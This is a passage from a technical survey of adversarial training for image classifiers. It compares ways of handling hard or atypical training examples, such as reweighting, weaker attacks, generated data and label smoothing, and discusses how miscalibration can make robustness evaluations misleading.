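The extra images improved performance quickly, but it began to fall again after five epochs. Even adding ten times as many new images as original ones did not prevent overfitting in this setting. Reducing the influence of hard images and adding a loss term like the one in TRADES raised the five-epoch results to 56.99% and 73.35%.

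Generated images can serve the same purpose. In experiments published in 2025, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and a million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It had 84.82% clean accuracy and 57.26% robust accuracy under A³, compared with 85.66% and 54.08% for their TRADES network without the generated images. Robust accuracy was 3.2 points higher, twice the gain from removing the 10,000 hardest images in plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. The training procedures also differed somewhat, so the generated images may not account for the whole difference.

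Models trained with much more generated data can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model that led RobustBench in June 2026 was trained with 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is only about one percentage point below that of the leaderboard's normally trained network. It is also a very large network, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the data.

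Hard examples still matter when there is more data. Lee and colleagues gained another half a point of robust accuracy by softening the labels of hard images, and softening only the labels of the generated images gave most of that gain. Evidently, models should not fit some generated images too closely, perhaps because some have the wrong label.

It is less clear whether generated images help with the rare kinds that Xu and colleagues studied. A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs may have had only one example of an unusual bird to learn from, so it might produce many more common birds but few new versions of the rare one. In that case, generated data would mainly improve robustness on typical images. Measuring robust accuracy separately on typical and atypical test images, with and without the generated data, would answer the question.

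## Changing the attack or the weight on hard examples

Removing a hard image also discards anything useful the network could have learned from it. A milder approach keeps every image but changes how strongly the attack may alter it, or how much its loss counts. Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard images more severely or more gently than on the rest, and methods of both kinds exist.

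### More weight on misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, argued for more severe training. In their main experiment, as described in the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they trained a classifier with ten-step PGD, then selected the 13% of training images it still misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during adversarial training drastically reduced robust accuracy, but doing the same with the correctly classified ones made little difference.

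Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), uses this loss for each image:

BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the unaltered image x, and λ is usually 6. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the cross-entropy on the attacked image x′ plus −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. The KL term comes from TRADES, which gives it the same weight for every image. In MART with λ = 6, the term's weight is 0.6 for an image with p = 0.9 and 4.8 for one with p = 0.2.

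The extra weight pulls the network's answer on the attacked copy towards its answer on the unaltered image, which may be wrong, rather than towards the correct label. *A3T* (2022) objects that networks misclassify an image because images of another class lie very close to it, and that MART fills the space around that image with new examples of both classes. It proposes using attacked copies with a lower loss, so that misclassified images have less effect on the decision boundary.

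Two related methods also give more weight to hard images. GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), increases an image's weight if the image is easy to attack, which suggests that it lies near the decision boundary. MAIL also gives more weight to images near the boundary, but it estimates their distance from the boundary using the network's probabilities.

### Weaker attacks on hard images

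Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, recommend the opposite. They argue that ten steps of PGD can push an image far across the decision boundary and into a region full of another class's images. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, a 20-step attack thoroughly mixed the two classes in the second-to-last layer. The mixing largely disappeared when they stopped the attack as soon as it succeeded.

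Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), therefore stops PGD early:

1. Start from the unaltered image and take PGD steps as usual.
2. Check at each step whether the network misclassifies the image.
3. Once it does, take τ more steps and stop. If it never does, take all the steps.

An easy image that withstands the attack gets the full ten steps, while an image that the network already misclassifies gets only τ steps, and τ can be 0. MART's experiment suggests that weakening the attack on misclassified images should do great harm.

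Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give the clean copy of an atypical image more weight in training and the attacked copy less. They accept Feldman's argument that memorising atypical images helps on clean data, but suspect that it does harm under attack. Their method, MeoW, learns a list of 2,048 common feature patterns during training and measures the distance d from each image's features to the nearest pattern. It multiplies the loss on the clean copy by exp(d/10) and the loss on the attacked copy by exp(−d/10). At a distance of 5, these weights are 1.65 and 0.61.

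This distance is only a rough substitute for the memorisation value. Zhang, Hong and Zhao update the list with features from misclassified images, so an image close to a pattern may be typical of the network's mistakes rather than of its class.

### Results under the same attack

The first five rows below come from Zhang, Hong and Zhao. The last two come from *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and use a slightly different network. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and only rows with the same network are comparable.

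| Network | Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 55.72% | 52.51% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | GAIRAT | 86.20% | 57.46% | 41.39% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | MAIL | 84.98% | 57.51% | 47.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | FAT | 87.93% | 55.30% | 52.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | MeoW | 87.03% | 57.73% | 53.92% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 87.49% | 54.37% | 50.96% |
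| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 57.47% | 50.89% |

The three methods that favour hard images all beat plain adversarial training under PGD, but none does under AutoAttack. There, GAIRAT scores 11 points below plain training and MAIL 5 points below, while MART only matches it and has almost 5 points lower clean accuracy. MART does somewhat better on harder datasets. With the same WideResNet-28-10, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 and 2.2 points.

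FAT gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.4 points of robust accuracy. On PreActResNet-18, a smaller network, *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured a gain of 2.3 points and a loss of 1.0. Weakening the attack on hard images is therefore far less harmful than MART's experiment implied, although it doesn't make the network more robust.

MeoW improves both figures, but it also adds a loss on clean images, which plain adversarial training lacks. TRADES already has such a loss, so it allows a fairer test of the weights. Adding MeoW's weights to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 84.37% to 85.07% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.00% to 55.60%. MeoW also nearly eliminated robust overfitting in a PreActResNet-18. Robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 55.07% at the best epoch to 54.61% at the end, whereas it fell from 52.81% to 45.30% in plain adversarial training.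 Assigning the same weights to images at random would show how much of this improvement depends on basing the weights on how atypical each image is.

### Images that matter for accuracy and for robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, asked whether the same images are responsible for clean and robust accuracy. They gave each image a score c, a running average of the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack. After epoch t,

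c(t) = α · c(t − 1) + (1 − α) · p(t)

where p(t) is the probability at that epoch and α controls how slowly the average changes. They call the 30% of images with the lowest scores "accuracy-crucial" and the 30% with the highest scores "robustness-crucial". These are simply the hardest and easiest images by this measure.

They then trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose loss normally gives the clean term a weight of 1 and the robustness term a weight of 6. At epoch 50, when the learning rate first fell, they changed one of these weights for one group of images and left everything else the same.

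| Images | Weight changed | Effect on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 30% | Clean, 1 to 1.5 | Much higher clean accuracy, severe robust overfitting |
| Hardest 30% | Clean, 1 to 0.5 | Much lower clean accuracy, less robust overfitting |
| Easiest 30% | Clean, to 1.5 or 0.5 | Little change |
| Hardest 30% | Robustness, 6 to 4 | Higher clean accuracy for a small loss of robustness |
| Easiest 30% | Robustness, 6 to 18 | Higher robust accuracy for a small loss of clean accuracy |

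Lowering the robustness weight on easy images lost more robustness per point of clean accuracy gained than lowering it on hard images. Raising the weight on hard images lost more clean accuracy per point of robustness gained than raising it on easy images. This fits the pruning results, in which removing hard images mainly lowered clean accuracy and removing easy ones mainly lowered robust accuracy.

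Ge and colleagues had to change the robustness weight much more on easy images than on hard ones to get effects of similar size. Hard images therefore still strongly influence the network for a given weight. They found that extra robustness reduces clean accuracy less when it comes from easy images.

Ge and colleagues recommend training hard images less robustly and easy ones more robustly. In their version of TRADES, the robustness weight rises evenly from the hardest image to the easiest, so with limits of 1 and 15, an image in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 8. Raising the upper limit, which mainly affects easy images, reduced robust overfitting. They suggest that robust overfitting happens because the network starts fitting hard images late in training, whose features conflict with those of easy images.

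Ge and colleagues also tried smaller attack steps on hard images in single-step training, which replaces PGD with one gradient step. Single-step training is fast, but robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to zero, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The smaller steps prevented this collapse in one such method, FastAT. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from longer training, because they had to take the original FastAT network from an epoch before the collapse. With GradAlign, a method designed to avoid the collapse, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.2.

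### Strong attacks and hard classes

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern between easy and hard classes. They adversarially trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them at 8/255. Around the best epochs, a larger training budget always increased robust accuracy on the easy classes. On the hardest classes, which included birds, cats and deer, robust accuracy fell once the training budget exceeded 8/255. By the end of training, larger budgets improved robust accuracy on every class, apparently because they reduced robust overfitting.

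To explain this, Wei and colleagues adapted the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one robust feature and many weak ones. They made the robust feature less reliable for one class than for the other. Training against a stronger attack makes the classifier rely more on this feature. They proved that, as a result, clean accuracy falls more and robust accuracy rises less for the class with the less reliable feature. This explains only part of the experiment, because the hard class in the artificial dataset still gains some robustness, whereas the hard classes in the real data lost robustness.

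Their remedy sets a separate budget for each class after every epoch:

budget for class k = (0.5 + tₖ) × 8/255

where tₖ is the class's robust training accuracy. A class with an accuracy of 40% gets a budget of 7.2/255, and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. Under AutoAttack, this change raised average robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and accuracy on the worst class from 20.1% to 22.8%. The full method, CFA, reaches 50.1% and 24.4%, but it also averages the network's weights over many epochs. Ordinary weight averaging alone gave 49.6% and 21.3%, so the class budgets account for only a small part of the improvement in average robustness.

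A weaker attack does not always help hard classes. FAT, which weakens the attack on individual hard images, had only 17.2% robust accuracy on its worst class. FAT can remove the attack on an image, while the formula above never reduces a class's budget below half its usual size.

### Are hard examples learned too little or too much?

MART and similar methods assume that attacks succeed on hard images because the network has not learned those images well enough. Wang and Liu (2025) dispute this in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They measured how much an attack changes a network's logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities. If a network has learned to resist the attack, its logits should be nearly the same before and after it.

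Wang and Liu calculated the mean squared change in the logits for test images, separately for those that the network classified correctly after the change and those that it got wrong. They did this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three settings:

| Training images | Change to test images | Images with the larger change in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Random noise | Wrong answers |
| Random noise | Random noise | Wrong answers, by a smaller margin |
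| Attacked with PGD | PGD, 20 steps | Correct answers |

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with other networks. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the network too consistent on the images where it fails. In their view, the attack then acts as noise and cannot help improve the decision boundary.

A small change in logits does not show that the network has learned an image well. Suppose the logits for three classes, the first of them correct, are 8, 0 and 0 for a clear image and 2, 1 and 0 for an ambiguous one. An attack changes them to 5, 2 and 0 for the clear image and to 1.2, 1.6 and 0 for the ambiguous one. The mean squared change is 4.3 for the clear image, which the network still gets right, and 0.3 for the ambiguous image, which it now gets wrong because it was unsure about that image before the attack.

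Many of the failures are also unrelated to consistency. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD, so about a third of its errors under attack are probably on images that it also misclassifies without the attack. The three settings differ in both the training and the test attack, which makes it harder to attribute the reversal to adversarial training. A fairer measure would divide the change in logits by the correct class's original lead and exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack.

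#### The resulting method

Wang and Liu's method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), adds a second term to the usual loss on attacked images. This term penalises any difference between the change in logits from the original image to the halfway point and the change from there to the attacked image. The logits should then change at a steady rate as the attack grows. Wang and Liu prove that a network that meets this condition exactly has no curvature in its response along the path between the two images, which should make the decision boundary smoother.

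The penalty is also zero if the logits do not change. It therefore doesn't directly counteract the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu describe, and it applies to every image, not only to those where the network fails. Better results with RPAT are evidence that smoothness helps, but they provide little evidence about whether networks learn hard images too much.

RPAT improves several existing methods. Wang and Liu added it to ReBAT, which averages a network's weights and lowers the learning rate more gradually. On a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 54.78% to 54.97%.

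### Weak attacks near the decision boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues studied training images that lie very close to the decision boundary. They define a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255).

One study adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then repeated the training with a weaker attack (0.8/255) or no attack on boundary images, which are correctly classified but close to the decision boundary. Robust accuracy hardly changed. Clean accuracy varied, and a suitable weak attack improved it. Weakening the attack on all the other correctly classified images greatly lowered robust accuracy. The study concludes that full-strength attacks on boundary images complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

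The two groups probably differ greatly in size, because the boundary group includes only images that fail under a very weak attack. Changing how a network trains on a small group will usually have a small effect, whatever images it contains. A better comparison would weaken the attack on an equal number of randomly chosen images, as MART's experiment did.

Their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), attacks boundary images with only a tenth of the usual budget. As the loss is written, images that the network already misclassifies also get the weaker attack. RAAT also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. A consistency term trains the network to match its prediction for this blend to the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

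Both teams tested their methods on a ResNet-18 and compared them with the same baselines. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The consistency method, from *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), trains the network to give similar predictions for two attacked copies of an image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
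| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| Consistency method | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| RPAT | 83.20% / 48.00% | 58.22% / 24.88% | 47.68% / 17.77% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 46.77% / 17.88% |

RAAT beats plain adversarial training on both measures, but its lead over the older consistency method is at most 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between training runs. Wang, Ye and colleagues report that the weaker attack and the consistency term each help on their own, but a consistency term that treats all images alike does nearly as well.

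### Whether these are the same hard examples

These experiments select quite different images, and only some of them are likely to be images that a network memorises.

| Work | Images selected |
|---|---|
| MART | Training images misclassified without an attack (13%) |
| Ge and colleagues | Training images with the lowest average probability for the correct class under attack (30%) |
| Wang and Liu | Test images misclassified under attack (about half) |
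| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Training images classified correctly but misclassified under a very weak attack |
| Lee and Chung | Training images that 60 networks all misclassify under attack at their best epochs (10% for ResNet-18) |

Wang and Liu's images come from the test set, so the network cannot have memorised them. Their conclusion and the memorisation account both imply that training harder on hard examples is a mistake. Wang and Liu reject the idea that networks learn these examples too little, while the memorisation account holds that networks fit them too closely. Connecting the two would require measuring the change in logits on training images before and after the network memorises them.

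The boundary experiment doesn't contradict the memorisation account either. Wang, Ye and colleagues used misclassified images without any attack throughout training, so they did not vary the attack on the images that were hardest at each stage. Even removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by less than a percentage point at the best epoch, and an effect that small could easily be mistaken for no change.

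An image can also move between groups during training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorts training images into five groups, by whether the network classifies them correctly and how it responds to the attack, and counts the images in each group at every epoch. An unusual photograph might be misclassified at first, become a boundary image as the network learns it, and be classified correctly under the full attack once the network has memorised it. RAAT would then attack the photograph at full strength again, so it may delay memorisation without preventing it.

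MART's experiment is harder to reconcile with the memorisation account. Leaving 13% of the images unattacked reduced robustness drastically, yet Lee and colleagues increased robustness by removing the hardest fifth. This may be because the network still trains on unattacked images and can fit them with features that an attacker can easily change, whereas it never sees removed images. But FAT also leaves many misclassified images with little or no attack, and it loses at most a point of robust accuracy. An experiment could train three networks, with the same 13% of images attacked in the first, unattacked in the second and removed in the third. Testing all three with AutoAttack would show whether the unattacked images cause the damage.

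## Softening the labels of hard examples

One can also change a hard image's label instead of removing the image, reweighting it or weakening the attack on it. The label affects both memorisation and calibration. Suppose that ten training photographs look alike to a network once an attacker has altered them, and that seven show cats and three show dogs. Without memorising, the best prediction for each is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", which would also be well calibrated on new images of the same kind. But each photograph has a one-hot label, which puts all the probability on one class. The average loss is then 0.61, and training can reduce it further only if the network tells the ten photographs apart and memorises each label. The network then becomes highly confident on them, and probably also on new images of that kind, where that confidence is unjustified. If all ten had the soft label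 (0.7, 0.3), the same prediction would already minimise the loss, so memorising could not reduce it further.

### One-hot labels as label noise

Dong and colleagues argue that in adversarial training, one-hot labels act like wrong labels for part of the training set. Some images naturally lie close to a class boundary, so a network should have low confidence in their worst-case attacked versions, but the one-hot label sets a target of full confidence. The network fits the clearer images first and memorises the one-hot labels of the others late in training. Dong and colleagues believe this memorisation causes robust overfitting. They don't claim that people labelled the photographs wrongly, although some of the hardest examples they display are difficult to recognise and may be mislabelled.

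They support this argument with two observations. Robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget is small, and separately trained networks largely agree on which images have a high loss under attack. Both observations fit the argument, but neither tests it directly. A small budget also leaves fewer hard-to-learn images, whatever their labels. Agreement between networks shows that the difficulty comes mostly from the data, but it does not show that the labels are the cause.

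A different team, Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang, made a related argument in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2022). According to the summary in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), an attacked image keeps the clean image's label even though the attack has distorted the image. That label may no longer match the true class probabilities, and the mismatch makes overfitting worse than in ordinary training. To correct this, Dong's team takes new labels from a robust network trained beforehand.

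A change of 8/255 is usually too small for a person to notice, so people would give the attacked image the same label as the original. The label is therefore noisy only relative to what a given network can learn from the attacked image. This weaker sense of noise still explains why fitting the label requires memorisation. It also implies that the right amount of softening depends on the network, since larger networks can fit more of the hard images under attack.

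### Labels from the network's own past predictions

Methods for ordinary training with wrong labels often discard suspicious images. Dong and colleagues wanted to keep every image, so they adapted temporal ensembling, which discourages a network from departing far from its own earlier predictions:

1. After each epoch, update a running average for every training image: 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the network's current probabilities for the unattacked image.
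2. Rescale this average so that its entries sum to 1, and call the result p̂.
3. Train on the attacked image x′ with the loss ℓ(f(x′), y) + w · ‖f(x′) − p̂‖², where w gradually rises to 30.

Suppose that w = 30, the label is "cat", and p̂ is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Raising the network's probability for "cat" from 0.6 to 1 would reduce the cross-entropy by 0.51 but increase the second term by 9.6. The loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.61. The average p̂ can still drift towards the label over many epochs, but the network can no longer jump to full confidence when the learning rate falls.

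In self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang proposed in 2020, each target starts as the one-hot label. After an initial period, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the target with a weighted average, for example 90% the old target and 10% the network's current prediction. It also gives less weight to images whose targets have become uncertain.

This can correct a wrong label but also replace a correct one. If the network keeps giving the true class of an unusual photograph a probability of 0.1, the target for that class falls below 0.5 after eight updates. Temporal ensembling, by contrast, keeps the original label in its loss.

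Dong and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table also includes co-teaching, which trains two networks, each only on the images that have a small loss under the other. Equal smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

| Method | Clean, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
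| Equal smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Temporal ensembling reduced the late decline from 5.9 points to 1.0, and self-adaptive training to 0.5. Both lowered clean accuracy slightly. Smoothing all labels equally helped at the best epoch but left most of the decline, so it seems to matter that the labels depend on the image. The gains were smaller when Lee and colleagues tested both methods on a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy under A³ was 52.94% with self-adaptive training, 52.84% with temporal ensembling and 51.80% with plain adversarial training.

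These comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. Dong and colleagues designed their loss to prevent overconfident predictions, but it is an assumption that the resulting confidence matches accuracy.

### Confidence that falls with the size of the attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele went further in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020), which trains a network to be unsure about attacked images in general. Half of each batch consists of clean images with one-hot labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the change that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, and the target depends on the size of that change:

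target = a · (one-hot label) + (1 − a) · (equal probability for every class), with a = (1 − size of change / ε)^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a perturbation one tenth the size of the budget gives the correct class a target probability of about 0.41. At half the budget, the target is almost uniform. The network should then stay at low confidence for perturbations larger than the budget, which it did not see in training. After training, it rejects any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold.

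"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning here, because the main tests measure how many attacked images get past the threshold, not whether confidence matches accuracy. A network that met its targets exactly would have a confidence of 0.1 on every image attacked at the full budget. If it still classified 40% of those images correctly, it would be underconfident on them by 30 percentage points. The softening also depends only on the attack, so changes of equal size soften the labels of a clear photograph and an ambiguous one equally.

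### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

Wu and colleagues' Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR) builds a separate label for each image from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's weights during training. The method therefore needs no separately trained teacher.

1. Give the unattacked image to the averaged copy and divide its raw class scores by a temperature τ. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, so the probabilities gradually become sharper.
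2. Choose a mixing weight λ, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the copy becomes more reliable.
3. If the copy prefers a wrong class, reduce λ for this image by the difference between the probabilities of the preferred class and the true class.
4. Set the label to λ times the copy's probabilities plus (1 − λ) times the one-hot label. Use it both to generate the attack and to train on the result.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and the copy's probabilities are 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for everything else. If the image shows a cat, the new label gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.24. If it shows a dog, λ falls to 0.6 and the new label gives "dog" 0.58 and "cat" 0.30. The third step guarantees that the true class keeps the highest probability.

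With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ADR raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best epoch and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the end of training. Clean accuracy at the best epoch was almost unchanged. Over five runs, robust accuracy under PGD averaged 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without it, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. Weight averaging reached 49.93% under AutoAttack by itself and 50.85% with ADR, so the soft labels improve robust accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

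#### Whether calibration improved

Wu and colleagues describe their labels as well calibrated, but their evidence is histograms of predictive entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Robust networks had higher entropy on their mistakes than on their correct answers. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 also had high entropy on images from CIFAR-100, most of which belong to classes it had never seen. ADR raised entropy further.

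Measuring calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy, so high entropy alone does not show that a network is well calibrated. It also does not show that the network can recognise unfamiliar images, as the RobustBench tests on such images showed.

Softer labels could make calibration worse. Most robust CIFAR-10 networks are already underconfident on clean images, so lowering their confidence further would increase their calibration error on those images. Softening is more likely to help on attacked images late in training, when the network has fitted nearly all its attacked training images but misclassifies about half or more of the attacked test images. Measuring ECE on clean and attacked images, at both the best epoch and the end of training, would show where softening helps.

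### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues soften the labels of hard images directly. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), works as follows:

1. Train adversarially with one-hot labels for 90 epochs. In each epoch, record which training images the network misclassifies without an attack.
2. Count the mistakes on each image and rescale the counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
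3. Choose λ, the target probability of the correct class for the hardest image. Set the target for every other image to 1 − (1 − λ)s, and divide the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels, starting before the learning rate falls and memorisation begins.

On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5. If the network misclassified the hardest image in all 90 epochs and the easiest in none, an image it misclassified in 36 epochs has s = 0.4. The target for that image is then 0.8 for the correct class and about 0.022 for each of the nine others.

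The table compares DPLS with other ways of reducing the influence of hard images. The comparison uses plain adversarial training and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Equal smoothing sets the correct class's target to 0.9 for every image, almost the same as the DPLS average of 0.897. Reweighting keeps one-hot labels but multiplies each image's loss by a factor that is smaller for harder images.

| Method | Clean | Robust (A³) |
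|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Hardest tenth removed | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Equal smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Reweighting by difficulty | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |

DPLS gained 2.2 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while equal smoothing gained only 0.2, so it matters which images get the soft labels. Lee and colleagues supported this with a separate test in which they softened only some of the training labels. Robust accuracy rose when they softened the labels of the hardest images and fell when they softened those of the easiest.

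Reweighting achieved about two thirds of the gain but lowered clean accuracy by about a point. Much of the benefit thus comes from giving hard images less influence, and changing the label adds to that benefit. A small loss weight slows memorisation, but the loss on the image is still lowest at full confidence, whereas a soft label makes it lowest at an intermediate confidence.

DPLS helped in more settings than pruning did. It raised robust accuracy under A³ by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on STL-10 with plain adversarial training, and by 1.1 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. It also helped by 1.5 points at a budget of 2/255, where removing hard images did harm. Robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the five harder CIFAR-10 classes and by 1.0 on the five easier ones, so the model cannot have improved just by shifting its predictions towards the easy classes.

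Every value of λ that Lee and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.9 raised robust accuracy, and 0.3 raised it most, to 54.29%. Lower values reduced clean accuracy, which fell to 85.20% at 0.1. They also prove, in a simplified model, that the best amount of smoothing increases with an example's difficulty.

Lee and colleagues do not report calibration error for any of these networks. DPLS softens labels by a fixed rule and, unlike AR-AdaLS, does not use validation images to correct them, so a hard image's target could be too low or too high for good calibration.

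### How miscalibration can hide an attack

Changing a network's confidence can also make the network seem more robust than it is. Many attacks search for a harmful change to the input by measuring how the network's probabilities respond. If those probabilities barely move, the attack may fail even though a harmful change exists.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with text classifiers. They applied temperature scaling, with a very small or very large temperature, to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. This changed the network's confidence but not its answers. Mean confidence was 97.1% for the ordinary network, 99.98% for the overconfident version and 50.00007% for the underconfident version, barely above the two-class minimum of 50%.

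The table gives accuracy under an attack that alters individual characters in a review. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that rescales the gradients, which makes networks extremely overconfident as a side effect.

| Network | No adjustment | Temperature set by calibration | Temperature set by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1% | – | – |
| Made overconfident | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
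| Made underconfident | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

Without temperature adjustment, three networks seem much more robust than the ordinary one. To check such a result, Raina and colleagues give a copy of the network a new temperature, attack the copy, and test the original on the altered texts. The two networks give every text the same answer, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original.

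They chose the temperature in two ways. The first was calibration, which sets it to the value that minimises the cross-entropy on labelled validation texts. This exposed the vulnerability of the overconfident networks but not of the underconfident one. The second was a direct search for the temperature at which the attack succeeds most often. It exposed the vulnerability of all three networks but takes much longer. Soft labels tend to lower confidence, so the direct search is probably the safer check for networks trained with them.

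The same problem can affect gradient attacks on images. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a wrong class's raw score is that class's probability p, and for the correct class it is p − 1. If the correct class's score is 120 above the next highest, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁵² or less. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by 40 reduces the gap to 3, which restores a usable gradient.

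Extreme underconfidence causes a different problem. When ten classes have almost equal probability, the gradient pushes up all nine wrong classes about equally instead of concentrating on the one that is easiest to reach. A temperature below 1 makes the strongest wrong class stand out. AutoAttack is less vulnerable to both problems because one of its attacks uses a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant.

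### The doubtful gain on SVHN

DPLS produced a striking result of this kind on SVHN. The table shows robust accuracy with plain adversarial training.

| Method | PGD | A³ | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 52.88% | 35.20% | 17.68 |
| Hardest tenth removed | 55.52% | 40.87% | 14.65 |
| Equal smoothing | 66.20% | 38.44% | 27.76 |
| DPLS | 76.53% | 42.01% | 34.52 |

DPLS seems to gain almost 24 points under PGD but gains only 6.8 under A³, so most of the improvement under PGD is false. Removing the hardest tenth of the images already gains 5.7 points under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result resembles gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack. They applied the soft labels only in the training loss to reduce the effect, and they regard the gain under A³ as real.

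Extreme miscalibration is a plausible but unproven cause. On SVHN, λ is 0.1, so the hardest image gets a uniform label with a probability of 0.1 for each digit. But the average target for the correct class is 0.94, so most images keep nearly one-hot labels. PGD also overestimates the robustness of the network trained with one-hot labels by more than 17 points, so something other than softening must contribute. With TRADES, the same λ had no such effect, and the difference between the two attacks was slightly smaller with DPLS than without it.

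Repeating the PGD test at several temperatures would help identify the cause of the false gain. If PGD accuracy fell close to the A³ figure at some temperature, miscalibration would explain most of that gain. Like PGD, A³ gives only an upper limit on true robustness, so the 6.8-point gain needs the same check.

The CIFAR-10 result is more secure. Accuracy under PGD and A³ differs by 4.4 points with DPLS and 4.6 without it. Lee and colleagues also used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, so misleading probabilities or gradients cannot affect it. DPLS raised accuracy under RayS from 61.13% to 62.14%. That is about half the gain under A³, but RayS is a much weaker attack. Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy with ADR fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew and barely changed when PGD took more than 16 steps. Both results are expected if the gradients are informative.

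### Features that classes share

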